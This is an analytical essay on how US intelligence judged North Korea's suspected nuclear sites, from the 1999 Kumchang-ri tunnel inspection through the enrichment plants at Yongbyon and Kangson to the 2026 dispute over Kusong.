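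The two governments reached a deal on 16 March. In the *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), North Korea promised "satisfactory access", with a first visit in May and further visits to settle concerns about the site's future use. The United States promised to "take a step to improve political and economic relations". That step was a pilot project, run by American charities, to help North Korea grow more potatoes. The statement does not mention cash or food aid.

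Accounts differ on whether North Korea received more than the potatoes in return for access. The US government said that it had refused to pay for access and that its food aid was humanitarian. Froscher writes in the CIA's journal that North Korea admitted the inspectors in return for 400,000 tons of food. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that North Korea accepted food instead of cash and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the sum it had first demanded. Press reports at the time mentioned a confidential document promising 500,000 tons. According to the Acronym Institute, Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House International Relations Committee, said the agreement smacked of "food for access".

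Some of these figures probably include the same grain. On 17 May, three days before the team entered the site, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced a donation of 400,000 tons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that this raised the year's total to 600,000 tons, from 500,000 in 1998. The increase was only 100,000 tons, although the United States had also pledged much of the 1998 food while it was negotiating. The timing strongly suggests that the food and the visit were related, but it is unclear how much of the food North Korea would have received anyway.

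### The visits

Days before the team left for Asia, DIA analysts briefed it on their evidence, including estimates of the cavity's size based on the volume of the spoil heaps. They ended by showing the team a plastic scale model of the mountain, with a peak that lifted off to reveal a cavern with a reactor inside.

The team visited Kumchang-ri from 20 to 22 May 1999. The State Department counted 14 members, while Wit remembers ten inspectors. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the department's report. The agreement allowed the Americans to measure and videotape all the underground areas of the main complex and photograph certain facilities on the surface. After a tour with the local official in charge, they spent two days underground, crossing the complex several times on a route they chose themselves to make sure they had covered it all. They saw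 no attempt to hide any part of it. On the surface they saw unfinished dams and an electric substation, as satellite images had indicated.

The department praised North Korea's "good cooperation", but Wit describes repeated disputes. The talks on ground rules nearly collapsed because the North Koreans thought a laser device for measuring the tunnels was a spying tool. One night the soldiers at the site heard beeping from the team's equipment locker and accused the team of hiding a transmitter, but the noise came from a dying battery. On the last day the North Koreans caught an American intelligence analyst sketching wooden barracks, which the rules put off limits. They ended the inspection and held the team for hours in a conference room surrounded by soldiers with fixed bayonets. The Americans had to leave all their notebooks behind to get out, but they kept the videotapes and other records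 of the tunnels, which Wit says were what they needed to reach a conclusion.

The State Department published its findings on 25 June. The digging was almost finished, nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no indication that anyone had ever installed equipment. The Federation of American Scientists lists the technical conclusions:

- The site contained no plutonium production reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction.
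- Its size and configuration made it unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like those at Yongbyon.
- It was "not well designed" for a reprocessing plant.
- With substantial modifications, it could support such a facility in the future.

The department concluded that the site did not, at that time, violate the Agreed Framework. Two days earlier, its spokesman, James Rubin, had said that "suspicions remain", according to the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999). The published findings did not include the tunnels' purpose.

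A second team went in May 2000 and found the same unfinished, empty complex, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The Clinton administration also planned to inspect other suspicious sites. Wit says those visits never happened, because the next administration chose confrontation.

### What an empty tunnel proves

Henry Sokolski, a non-proliferation specialist, said in March 1999, before the visit, that North Korea had had almost a year to "clean out" the site, according to CBS News' *N. Korea* (1999). Sceptics later added that satellites had detected more vehicles and people there shortly before the visit. Rubin replied that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would be expected. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that North Korea had removed a reactor, but in giving it he also conceded Wit's point from the previous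 October, because if it was too early for equipment, a site intended for a reactor would have been as empty as one with no nuclear purpose.

The condition of the tunnels is better evidence than their emptiness. Trucks can take machinery away in a few nights, but heavy equipment usually leaves foundations, bolts and cable runs. The team found mostly bare rock, so removal is unlikely. Bare rock does not rule out a nuclear installation planned for later, but excavation was nearly complete, and the space was the wrong size and shape for a reactor. If North Korea had planned a reactor there, it would probably have dug a suitable hall by then.

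The site's layout is much stronger evidence than its emptiness, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that the site is meant for a reactor or reprocessing plant. A site meant for either has an 80 per cent chance of being empty on the day of the visit, because the equipment has not yet arrived or has already been removed. A site with some other purpose has a 90 per cent chance of being empty. Finding it empty therefore multiplies the odds of a reactor or reprocessing plant by 0.8/0.9, and the probability falls from 50 to 47 per cent. Now suppose an empty site has a 10 per cent chance of an unsuitable layout if it was meant for a reactor or reprocessing plant, and an 80 per cent chance if it was not. Finding an unsuitable layout then multiplies the odds by a further 0.1/0.8, and the probability falls to 10 per cent.

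| Belief before the visit | After finding it empty | After studying the layout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 90% | 89% | 50% |

An analyst who was 90 per cent sure beforehand, as some at the DIA may have been, could still give even odds after seeing the same evidence. The result also depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If North Korea might well have planned to widen the tunnels later, that figure could be 40 per cent, and an analyst who started at 50 per cent would end at 31 per cent. The department's remark about substantial modifications leaves this possibility open, though Wit says the changes would have taken years.

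The second visit adds less evidence than it seems to. We would expect a year without any work at an abandoned or unimportant tunnel, but also at a secret plant that had been exposed. After August 1998, North Korea had little reason to finish a hidden reactor at such a well-known site.

The published judgement on the layout also covers only reactors and reprocessing plants, not weapons stores or centrifuge halls, which need a different kind of space. The Nuclear Threat Initiative still classes the site as nuclear storage, status unknown. It cites a defector's claim that the tunnels ventilated exhaust from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. The defector was a North Korean major whom China questioned and then sent back, and his story reached the public through a translated Chinese report in a South Korean magazine. His claim should carry very little weight, particularly since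 it would require a duct about 30 kilometres long.

Kumchang-ri was not the plutonium plant the DIA had said it was. The agencies were right about the site's existence and location but wrong about its function, and they needed people underground with measuring equipment to find that out.

### A probable explosives test site nearby

In February 2026, *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) described a small outdoor facility about one kilometre from the Kumchang-ri tunnels as a probable site for testing the explosives used in nuclear weapons. An implosion bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze its nuclear core, and designers can test these explosives with a harmless substitute, such as natural uranium, in place of the core. North Korea has another probable site for such tests at Yongdok-dong, 15 kilometres away.

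Officials from several North Asian countries had told the Institute for Science and International Security that there was a test site at Kumchang-ri, but not exactly where. The institute searched Google Earth images of the area around the tunnels and found a bunker with sloping earth banks on three sides, next to a cleared pad in an isolated valley. The pad has what look like blast craters 5 to 7.8 metres wide, compared with 1.7 to 3 metres at Yongdok-dong. The facility was already there in images from 2010. Part of the bunker lost its roof in early 2025, and the institute thinks it may no longer work.

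In 2016, the group Strategic Sentinel had labelled the same place a missile launch site. The craters and the bunker fit explosives testing better, and the officials' tip independently supports that explanation. Even so, the identification relies on satellite images and the institute's unnamed sources, and no inspector has visited the site.

The facility does not show that the DIA was right after all. It is above ground, has an entirely different purpose from a reactor, and appears in images taken ten years after the last American visit to the tunnels. Its closeness to the tunnels is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the institute searched there on a tip that named Kumchang-ri.

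## The enrichment programme that was found late

American analysts had found a real site at Kumchang-ri but misjudged its function. They were right that North Korea was buying centrifuge parts for uranium enrichment, but for years they did not know where the centrifuges were, how many there were or whether any were running. In November 2010 North Korea showed a finished enrichment plant to three American visitors. One of them, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker, wrote in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that the plant had been "undetected".

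Outsiders had known about the enrichment programme for eight years and had long had the building on their maps, so "found late" is only partly right. They had missed the building's new use, at least as far as is publicly known, and the place where the centrifuges had been before.

### Khan's help and the trail of purchases

Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the Agreed Framework, told Congress in 1995 that North Korea could break the deal and would probably do so with centrifuges, according to remarks quoted in a Congressional Research Service report (2006). His team had not demanded wider inspections because it thought North Korea would refuse, and had left the intelligence agencies to detect any secret enrichment.

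The first hints came before the agreement. In 1987 a West German company, Leybold, reportedly sent North Korea a small annealing furnace, which is useful for making centrifuge rotors but also has many other uses. Much more help came from Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb and that also wanted North Korean missiles. Pakistan was short of cash in the mid-1990s, when payment for the missiles probably fell due, but it could offer centrifuge technology instead. Khan apparently visited North Korea 13 times. By early 1998 intelligence agencies counted about nine flights a month from North Korea to Pakistan.

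A Pakistani official involved in the investigation of Khan said that from 1997 to 2000 North Korea ordered parts for the P-1, Pakistan's older centrifuge. The Hudson Institute's *Politics and Verification Lessons of North Korea* cites research that dates the training of North Koreans in centrifuge work to 1993, the year before the Agreed Framework.

The amount Khan supplied is far less clear. One Japanese press report mentioned 2,000 to 3,000 finished rotors, enough for a plant. In February 2004, after Khan had confessed to nuclear smuggling, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, said investigators had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. He reversed himself in his 2006 memoir, describing a delivery to North Korea around 2000 that *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) calls a starter kit of 24 centrifuges. A kit of that size would let engineers copy the machine but would enrich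 very little uranium.

North Korea denied receiving anything. Harrison (2008), in *What AQ Khan Knows*, pointed out that either Musharraf or Kim Jong Il had to be lying, and that Pakistan was keeping foreign interrogators away from Khan, who could have told them which one it was. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Khan later claimed that he had passed North Korean money to a Pakistani general in 1998 in exchange for nuclear know-how. He had an interest in showing that he had not acted alone.

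### A disputed admission and a one-page estimate

In 1999 and 2000, the Clinton administration was too suspicious to certify to Congress that North Korea had no enrichment effort. Large purchases came to light in 2001. In the summer of 2002, American agencies concluded that a secret programme existed and had probably begun in the late 1990s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

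That October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang with the accusation. Kelly said that the first deputy foreign minister, Kang Sok Ju, acknowledged the programme. The Korea specialist Selig Harrison (2005) reports in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that North Korea's foreign minister later gave another version. In that version, Kang said that his country was "entitled" to such a programme, or to something even more powerful, and would neither confirm nor deny what it had. Luse and Jannuzi, two Senate staff members who visited in January 2004, recorded that Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan told their group that nobody had admitted anything, and that the country had no enrichment programme, no facilities and no scientists trained for one.

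The difference between being entitled to something and having it could easily get lost in a tense meeting held through interpreters. Ambiguity also suited North Korea. A general told Harrison in April 2004 that keeping the world guessing "strengthens our deterrent posture". Kang gives no location or number of machines in any of these accounts, so even a clear admission would have added little to what the Americans already believed.

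On 19 November 2002 the CIA gave Congress a one-page unclassified estimate of North Korea's centrifuge programme. The agency said that the programme had begun in about 2000, and that in 2001 North Korea had started seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities. North Korea had also obtained equipment suitable for feeding uranium into centrifuges and withdrawing it. The CIA had "recently learned" that the North was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year once fully operational, which could be "as soon as mid-decade".

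The page did not give the plant's location or explain how the CIA had learned of it. The Congressional Research Service thought the evidence could be photographs of a building site, but that the vague wording suggested a defector. Officials also differed on how far the programme had advanced. Kelly called it "several years old", while others told Congress and allies that it was in its "early stages", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

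Doubts about the plant appeared in the press within months. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, collects several of them. In 2003 an American intelligence official told USA Today that the CIA was "not certain there even is" a plant. A later CIA report to Congress mentioned only a "goal" of building one, and the next omitted the programme. A former State Department official, however, thought North Korea had probably imported enough components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, though he did not know how many it had assembled. A congressional source said the country still lacked certain critical items.

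The search for the enrichment site also went badly. By 2006 a State Department official was saying the administration had narrowed the possibilities to three sites, but intelligence officials said the CIA did not know the location. Outside observers had suggested Yongjo-ri, Hagap, Taechon, Pyongyang and Ch'onma-san. Commercial satellite images of Hagap showed little besides tunnel entrances.

### Harrison against Reiss and Gallucci

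Harrison accused the Bush administration of presenting a worst case as fact, as it had on Iraq. He thought it wanted to bring Japan and South Korea back into line with its own policy on North Korea. Japan's prime minister had visited Pyongyang less than three weeks before Kelly did, and South Korea was planning rail links with the North.

Harrison's best evidence was the purchasing record, which often showed North Korea trying to buy equipment but not receiving it. In April 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped 22 tons of aluminium tubes, the first part of an order for 200 tons. In 1999 North Korea tried to buy two frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Analysts at the US Department of Energy thought this suggested only a pilot plant. Japan blocked an order for three more converters in 2003. A plant big enough for weapons would need hundreds, according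 to an International Institute for Strategic Studies study that Harrison cites. The United States had also failed to persuade China that the programme existed. China's deputy foreign minister said in 2004 that he did not know whether it did.

Harrison's technical argument was weaker. He thought enrichment would take an enormous supply of electricity, but centrifuge plants use very little. He also quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, who estimated that 1,300 high-performance centrifuges would take three years to make the 60 kilograms of material for a basic bomb. At that rate, 2,000 machines would make about 31 kilograms a year, enough for one such bomb every two years. Harrison's case therefore depended on North Korea being unable to build and run that many machines. He doubted that a country that could not make engines for its MiG fighters could do so.

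He also argued that North Korea might want only low-enriched uranium, to fuel the two power reactors promised under the Agreed Framework. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows such enrichment under inspection. But he conceded that any enrichment broke an earlier pledge to South Korea, which the Agreed Framework had reaffirmed.

The sharpest reply came from Gallucci and Mitchell Reiss, who had recently stepped down as the State Department's director of policy planning. Their Foreign Affairs article, "Dead to Rights", rejected almost everything in Harrison's case, according to Talking Points Memo. One Free Korea's blog post *Yes, Selig Harrison, North Korea Cheated* quotes the article's central paragraph. Gallucci and Reiss cited the Clinton administration's suspicions as proof that the charge was not partisan. They wrote that by mid-2002 American officials had clear proof that the North had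 got hold of equipment and materials for a centrifuge plant, which could supply two or more weapons a year once it was finished.

This claim is narrower than the CIA's, because a country can own the parts for a plant without having started to build one. The two former officials had a strong answer to Harrison's suggestion that there might be "no coherent program at all", but in that paragraph they did not defend the CIA's statement that construction was under way. Harrison (2005) returned to that gap in *Crafting Intelligence* in March 2005, writing that mid-decade had come and the administration had still shown no evidence of a plant.

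At the end of that month a presidential commission on American intelligence published its report. President George W. Bush had set up the commission, chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, after the agencies' failure over Iraq's supposed weapons. The Robb-Silberman commission kept its detailed findings on North Korea and Iran secret. In public it said that the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programmes of many of the world's most dangerous actors, and in some cases less than they had known five or ten years earlier. It did not say which cases it meant, so the remark does not settle the argument over the 2002 estimate. But it gives no support to the assumption that the classified evidence must be much better than the public evidence.

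### Lower confidence in 2007

In February 2007, two weeks after the United States and North Korea had reached a new agreement, Senator Jack Reed asked intelligence officials what had become of the enrichment programme. One Free Korea's *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea’s Uranium Program* (2007) reproduces the exchange. Joseph DeTrani, who oversaw intelligence on North Korea, replied that the agencies had had "high confidence" that North Korea was acquiring what it needed for a production-scale programme, but now believed only "at the mid-confidence level" that the programme still existed.

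The agencies define moderate confidence to mean that analysts interpret the information in different ways or cannot fully corroborate it, according to the newspaper report *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*. Reed told the paper that the administration might have confused North Korea's ambitions with its accomplishments. DeTrani complained of "considerable misinterpretation" and said in a statement that all the agencies had at least moderate confidence that the effort was continuing, according to Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*.

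Both men had a point. A judgement about past purchases can differ from one about current activity without contradicting it. But neither of DeTrani's statements repeated the 2002 claim that North Korea was building a plant. Arms Control Wonk (2007) printed written questions from Senator Carl Levin asking the agencies whether that claim still stood. Another official told Arms Control Today that there was a "spectrum" of possibilities, including an advanced programme that North Korea had halted. In November the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that intelligence officials still did not know where the programme was based and had become less sure of its scope.

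However, a sample of aluminium tubing that North Korea handed over carried traces of highly enriched uranium, according to One Free Korea. The particles could have come from a North Korean centrifuge or arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan. If they came from Pakistan, they would confirm Khan's help but would not show that North Korea had enriched uranium itself.

North Korea ended the denials on its own in June 2009, when it announced that it would begin enriching uranium on an experimental basis. In September it told the UN Security Council that the experiments had entered their "completion phase".

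### What Hecker saw

Hecker asked to see the technology, and on 12 November 2010 he went to Yongbyon with two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. It was his fourth visit to the complex. On his earlier trips to the country, officials had always denied any enrichment.

Hecker's hosts led the group into what looked like a new building at the fuel fabrication plant, then up polished granite steps to an observation deck. Hecker had expected a few small cascades, but through the windows he saw two halls, which the hosts said were each about 50 metres long, with closely spaced centrifuges running the full length in three double lines. The casings were about 20 centimetres wide and 1.8 metres high. The chief process engineer said there were 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment output. He said they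 were making fuel for a new reactor, enriched to an average of 3.5 per cent uranium-235. The control room had flat screens and digital displays and would have fitted into a modern American plant, whereas the older rooms at Yongbyon looked decades out of date.

The engineer denied that the machines were P-1s and said that their rotors contained iron. This suggested that the machines were P-2s, which are faster and have steel rotors. Albright and Brannan (2011) agreed in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* and noted that Iran had filled its main plant with the less advanced P-1.

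Hecker later worked out that he had visited the building in February 2008, when it was the workshop for metal fuel rods. He had gone there to check that North Korea had disabled it under the disarmament deal then in force. A photograph in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) shows an empty machine shop at the fuel plant, with its lathes gone. Removing the old equipment under the deal had left North Korea with a spare industrial building.

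The hosts said that work had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had finished about 19 months later, a few days before the visit. Hecker called this timeline "not credible", because the materials are hard to get and cascades are hard to run smoothly. Iran had needed about 20 years to buy, build and operate cascades on this scale. Hecker thought North Korea had most likely made the machines and got them working somewhere else over many years, then moved them in.

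38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) traced the renovation back to the summer of 2009 in satellite pictures. The pictures also show a new blue roof, but they did not reveal the layout because much of the work went on under existing roofs. Analysts had already spotted the pit for the new reactor from above, on the same site and in the same year.

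Hecker also could not confirm that the plant was running. According to his trip report, he asked his hosts whether it was operating at that moment and got an emphatic yes. That is hard to reconcile with 38 North's suggestion that they may have used "operational" to mean ready to run. The supporting equipment is a stronger reason to doubt that the plant was running. From it, 38 North inferred that the hall could have begun enriching gradually in 2012.

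### What 2010 settled

Hecker wrote that the intelligence in 2002 was not faulty and blamed the Bush administration for abandoning the Agreed Framework without preparing for the consequences. His judgement of the intelligence is too generous to the CIA if it applies to the whole estimate.

| CIA claim, November 2002 | Evidence after the 2010 visit |
|---|---|
| The effort began about 2000 | Probably years too late. Hecker thinks it may have started in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up with Khan's help |
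| North Korea was seeking materials in bulk | Well supported |
| It was building a plant | Possible, but nobody has publicly confirmed a plant from that time |
| The plant could supply two or more bombs a year | About the right scale for the hall at Yongbyon, which Hecker thought could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year |
| It could be fully operational by mid-decade | Unconfirmed. The hall at Yongbyon dates from 2009 and 2010 |

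Harrison was wrong about what North Korea could build. Hecker (2010) had long believed in the programme, and even he was stunned by the size of the plant at Yongbyon, which had 2,000 centrifuges. But his visit did not show that the plant described in 2002 had existed. North Korea could have started one then and hidden it, or it could have struggled until 2009 with blocked shipments and broken rotors.

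The plant's purpose was also unclear. Hecker estimated that in a year the same machines could make up to two tonnes of reactor fuel or, if the cascades were rearranged, 40 kilograms of bomb material. He believed this hall was for fuel, since it made little sense to put a bomb plant on a site that inspectors knew and then invite foreigners in. He also thought it "highly likely" that North Korea had a second, secret plant for weapons.

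In February 2011 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, also told senators that the scale of the plant implied a long effort and a "clear prospect" of other enrichment sites (Crail, 2011, *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*). A UN panel reportedly reached a similar conclusion, but China blocked the formal release of its findings. One possible site is Kangson, which may have been operating before 2010.

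An estimate like the CIA's combines several claims that can be wrong independently. The agency was right about what North Korea wanted, probably wrong about when the work had started, and unable to say where it was being done. The purchases that justified high confidence about North Korea's aim gave very little indication of the location. Knowing the aim was enough for diplomats to demand an explanation but not for military planners to choose a target. Even a perfect map of the sites would have gone out of date, because the building that became the centrifuge hall was still a disabled fuel workshop in early 2008.

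## Disputed buildings at Kangson, Kusong and Yongbyon

After visiting Yongbyon in 2010, Hecker believed that North Korea had a second, secret enrichment plant. The most likely candidate is a large walled building at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The building is visible on Google Earth and its location became public in 2018, but specialists disagreed about its purpose for the next six years.

### How Kangson became public

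The Kangson site was farmland until 2001. The main hall was under construction by April 2002, and its exterior was complete by January 2003. It stands near the steel town of Chollima, a kilometre from the expressway between Pyongyang and the port of Nampo. In *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, the journalist Ankit Panda (2018) cites a US intelligence source who said that American agencies noticed the building work in 2007 but did not link it to the nuclear programme until 2010. The 2007 date is a little odd, because builders had finished the outside of the hall four years earlier, but the source may have meant later work on the compound.

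If North Korea built the hall for centrifuges, the CIA was right when it estimated in November 2002 that an enrichment plant was under construction, but it had apparently not noticed the building. Panda also thinks the estimate was probably based on North Korea's attempts to import parts.

The public heard about the site in May 2018. In *Revisiting Kangsong*, David Albright (2018) says he decided to reveal the suspicion after months of discussing it with officials from several governments. The Washington Post, citing his work, described an underground plant. An April 2002 picture of the half-built hall later suggested that it had no underground section.

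Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), in California, then searched for the building. They knew from press reports that US intelligence called it Kangson, an old name for Chollima. They compared the large facilities around the town with state media coverage of visits by North Korea's leaders, and found one that had never appeared in that coverage. A US government source confirmed to Panda that this was the building.

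### The case for enrichment in 2018

The main hall measured about 50 by 110 metres, large enough to hold thousands of centrifuges. A one-kilometre wall surrounded the compound, which had its own housing blocks of up to seven storeys. Large trucks visited regularly. A monument or mural faced the hall, as at other military sites that a leader has visited. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the roof was free of snow while neighbouring roofs were covered, so something inside was giving off heat.

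"We can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant," Lewis told Panda, though he was sure that it was a sensitive defence site. All of these clues would also fit an arms factory. The specific evidence for enrichment came mostly from defectors and unnamed officials, whose claims outsiders could not check.

In 2017, the DIA estimated that North Korea had enough bomb material for at least 60 weapons and was adding enough for 12 more each year. One of Panda's sources said this estimate assumed that both Kangson and Yongbyon were enriching uranium.

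### Heinonen's objections and the 2024 photographs

In 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, argued that Kangson was more likely a workshop that made and tested centrifuge parts. He accepted that North Korea probably had an enrichment plant outside Yongbyon, and that the hall at Kangson had room for 5,000 to 6,000 P-2 centrifuges. But North Korea would also need a parts workshop, because 5 to 10 per cent of centrifuges have to be replaced each year even when things go well. The distinction matters to an attacker because bombing an enrichment plant stops its production at once, while bombing a parts workshop reduces production elsewhere only slowly.

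In late August 2024 the IAEA still said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Two weeks later, North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un at a uranium enrichment plant. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that the outline of the outer walls in one photograph matched an annex added to Kangson's main hall that spring. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that November, Rafael Grossi said the photographs were consistent with both the main building and the annex. He called Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility, and the agency has treated it as one since.

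Kangson is almost certainly an enrichment plant today. The hall in the photographs matches the shape of the building there, which American intelligence had picked out years before. Matching a room's shape is weaker evidence than inspecting it, but if the photographs show somewhere else, North Korea must have been fitting out another hall with the same outline in the same year.

It is less certain that Kangson housed centrifuges in 2020. North Korea turned a fuel workshop at Yongbyon into a centrifuge hall in under two years, and could have done the same at Kangson after Heinonen wrote. Lewis and Lair (2025) estimated from the photographs that the main hall at Kangson gives each centrifuge more floor space than any other North Korean hall they studied, and that newer halls pack them more tightly. This suggests that the layout at Kangson is old, which is some evidence against such a late conversion.

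### Which clues were misleading

Heinonen's first objection concerned the floors. Windows in an image from January 2003 suggested a second storey with a heavy concrete floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that weigh several hundred kilograms each, which he thought too heavy for an upper floor. He also doubted that engineers would put delicate machines beneath a heavy floor that an earthquake could bring down. Photographs of the new Yongbyon plant in June 2026 show cascades on both floors, so North Korea is willing to put centrifuges upstairs, though the photographs don't reveal how Kangson is laid out. Heinonen had also noticed windows in the roof, which suggested a single tall hall in the middle of the building, as in a machine shop. The extra height would be wasted on centrifuges but would not prevent their use.

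Heinonen could not see any air-conditioning units at Kangson, although they are visible at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that Khan ran. In March 2026, Grossi said in a statement quoted by CSIS that the new building at Yongbyon had a power supply and cooling capacity similar to Kangson's. The IAEA therefore thinks Kangson has cooling equipment. Grossi did not say where it is or when it was installed, so Heinonen may have been right that nothing was visible in 2020.

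The objection about cylinders was harder to answer. A plant of this size should receive or send out 40 to 60 large cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year, and a UN panel reported in August 2020 that the governments watching Kangson had not noticed any. But cylinders are easy to miss. If there were 60 transfers a year and each left a cylinder in the open for an hour, one would be in view less than 1 per cent of the time. A satellite taking one picture a day would catch two or three a year, and one taking a picture a week would probably catch none. The hall also has an opening on its western side that looks large enough for trucks, according to Panda, so crews may have unloaded indoors. Governments with continuous surveillance would have had a better chance of seeing a cylinder, but it is unclear how closely any of them were watching.

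Heinonen also found no workshops for assembling and repairing centrifuges, and no place for treating new machines or decontaminating broken ones. The published photographs don't settle whether the site has these facilities. North Korea may do the work somewhere else, despite the risk of damaging centrifuges on the road. According to the IAEA, it enlarged a support building beside the main hall in May 2024 and joined the two with a covered shelter.

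Some of the 2018 clues also turned out to be poor evidence. Heinonen had pointed out that North Korea puts monuments at many ordinary factories, and the new enrichment plant at Yongbyon has none. The melted snow showed that the hall was warm, but a machine shop would be warm too. Lewis's suggestion that enrichment might have begun in 2003 is weak, because crews were still working on the interior that January, when snow on the roof had already partly melted.

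The building's size was a better clue. Lewis and Lair found that the first two enrichment halls at Yongbyon and the original halls at Kahuta are all 93 metres long inside, and that the central hall of the new Yongbyon plant is about 95 metres long. North Korea seems to have kept reusing a layout it got from Khan.

Heinonen's main mistake was to assume that equipment he could not see was absent. He did add that only an inspection could establish what Kangson was for, and none has taken place yet. It is unclear whether he has responded to the photographs or changed his mind. 38 North, which published his case, was calling Kangson a suspected enrichment facility by June 2025.

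### The second plant at Yongbyon

Outsiders publicly warned about the next enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, about six months after workers dug the first pits, compared with 17 years at Kangson. CSIS found that workers began digging square pits for the foundations of a large building in mid-December 2024. By April 2025 they had put up a two-storey steel frame around a central hall and were building a security wall around the site. On 9 June, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the building had dimensions and features similar to Kangson's.

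The new building is inside Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear complex in the country, and analysts could now compare it with Kangson. CSIS measured the main building at Kangson at about 115 by 52 metres, close to the size of the new one. In November 2025, images showed six possible heat exchangers on the new building's south-east side, according to The Independent. The main puzzle was its location, 1.8 kilometres north of the existing centrifuge halls and much closer to the laboratory where North Korea extracts plutonium.

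Analysts identified the new building by its resemblance to the one at Kangson, so if Kangson had been a false alarm, the new building would probably have become a second one. In April 2026, CSIS noted that no official statement had yet specifically confirmed the new building's purpose.

The confirmation came from North Korea, when state media published the photographs of Kim Jong Un's June 2026 visit. Days later, the IAEA said that the interior was consistent with what it had seen of the new building, as Davenport reported. The agency could compare the two because it had satellite images from before the roof went on. In its August report, the agency put the building's capacity at up to 28 cascades, but it could not confirm how many centrifuges each contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest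 Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

North Korea itself has disclosed much of what the public can be sure of, through the 2010 visit by Hecker's group and the photographs of 2024 and 2026. State media also published pictures from inside the older Yongbyon plant in January 2025. The 2024 and 2025 photographs allowed VERTIC to discard most of its earlier scenarios. It had estimated that North Korea could have made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) put the figure at up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025.

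All the halls that North Korea has shown since 2010 appear to be in buildings that outsiders had already located. The pictures have settled arguments about what the buildings are used for but added no sites to the public list.

### The row over Kusong

There is much less evidence for an enrichment plant at Kusong, about 50 kilometres north-west of Yongbyon. On 6 March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told a parliamentary committee that there were enrichment facilities at Yongbyon, Kusong and Kangson, according to Financial News (2026). Neither his government nor the United States had officially identified Kusong as a nuclear site before, The Korea Times reported. Chung attributed the information to the IAEA, but this was apparently corrected later, according to 38 North.

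In April the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that Washington was unhappy. The unification ministry replied on 17 April that it knew of no American protest and no limits on intelligence sharing. It said Chung had relied on public information, including international research reports, and that it understood the United States had accepted this explanation, according to The Standard's *South Korea says not aware of US protest over ministers remarks*. Four days later, Adnkronos' *North Korea, US limits data sharing with Seoul after leak* (2026) relayed South Korean reports that the United States had been sharing less satellite information since the start of the month. Unnamed sources later told The Korea Times that the limits covered North Korea's nuclear facilities, including one at Kusong. The South Korean military said its readiness had not suffered.

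The ministry was right that claims about Kusong were already public. In 2016 Albright discussed reports that the area had an underground plant for developing centrifuges in the 1990s and early 2000s. Officials had suggested to him that it was probably at the Panghyon aircraft factory. A March 2022 satellite image published by Daily NK shows two entrances to an underground facility at the foot of a mountain beside the factory.

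But Albright's report concerned a development plant that might have closed long ago, whereas Chung was talking about the present. A serving minister may also have access to secret intelligence, so when he names a place he seems to confirm it, even if his only source is an old report.

The reported American reaction makes a site at Kusong somewhat more likely. If the United States did complain that Chung had leaked secrets, it presumably has some intelligence about the place, though it may have only a suspicion that it did not want a minister to repeat. Kusong could also be a site that Panda or Heinonen mentioned without naming. Panda wrote in 2018 that US military intelligence had detected a third enrichment site, and Heinonen expected North Korea to have an early research plant whose location nobody had made public.

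The IAEA has not confirmed the suspected enrichment site at Kusong. Grossi's statement in November 2026, reported in AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026), mentions enrichment only at Kangson and Yongbyon. Public sources on Kusong give only a probable location and second-hand claims about what was there more than 20 years ago. Nothing published shows what is inside the mountain now.

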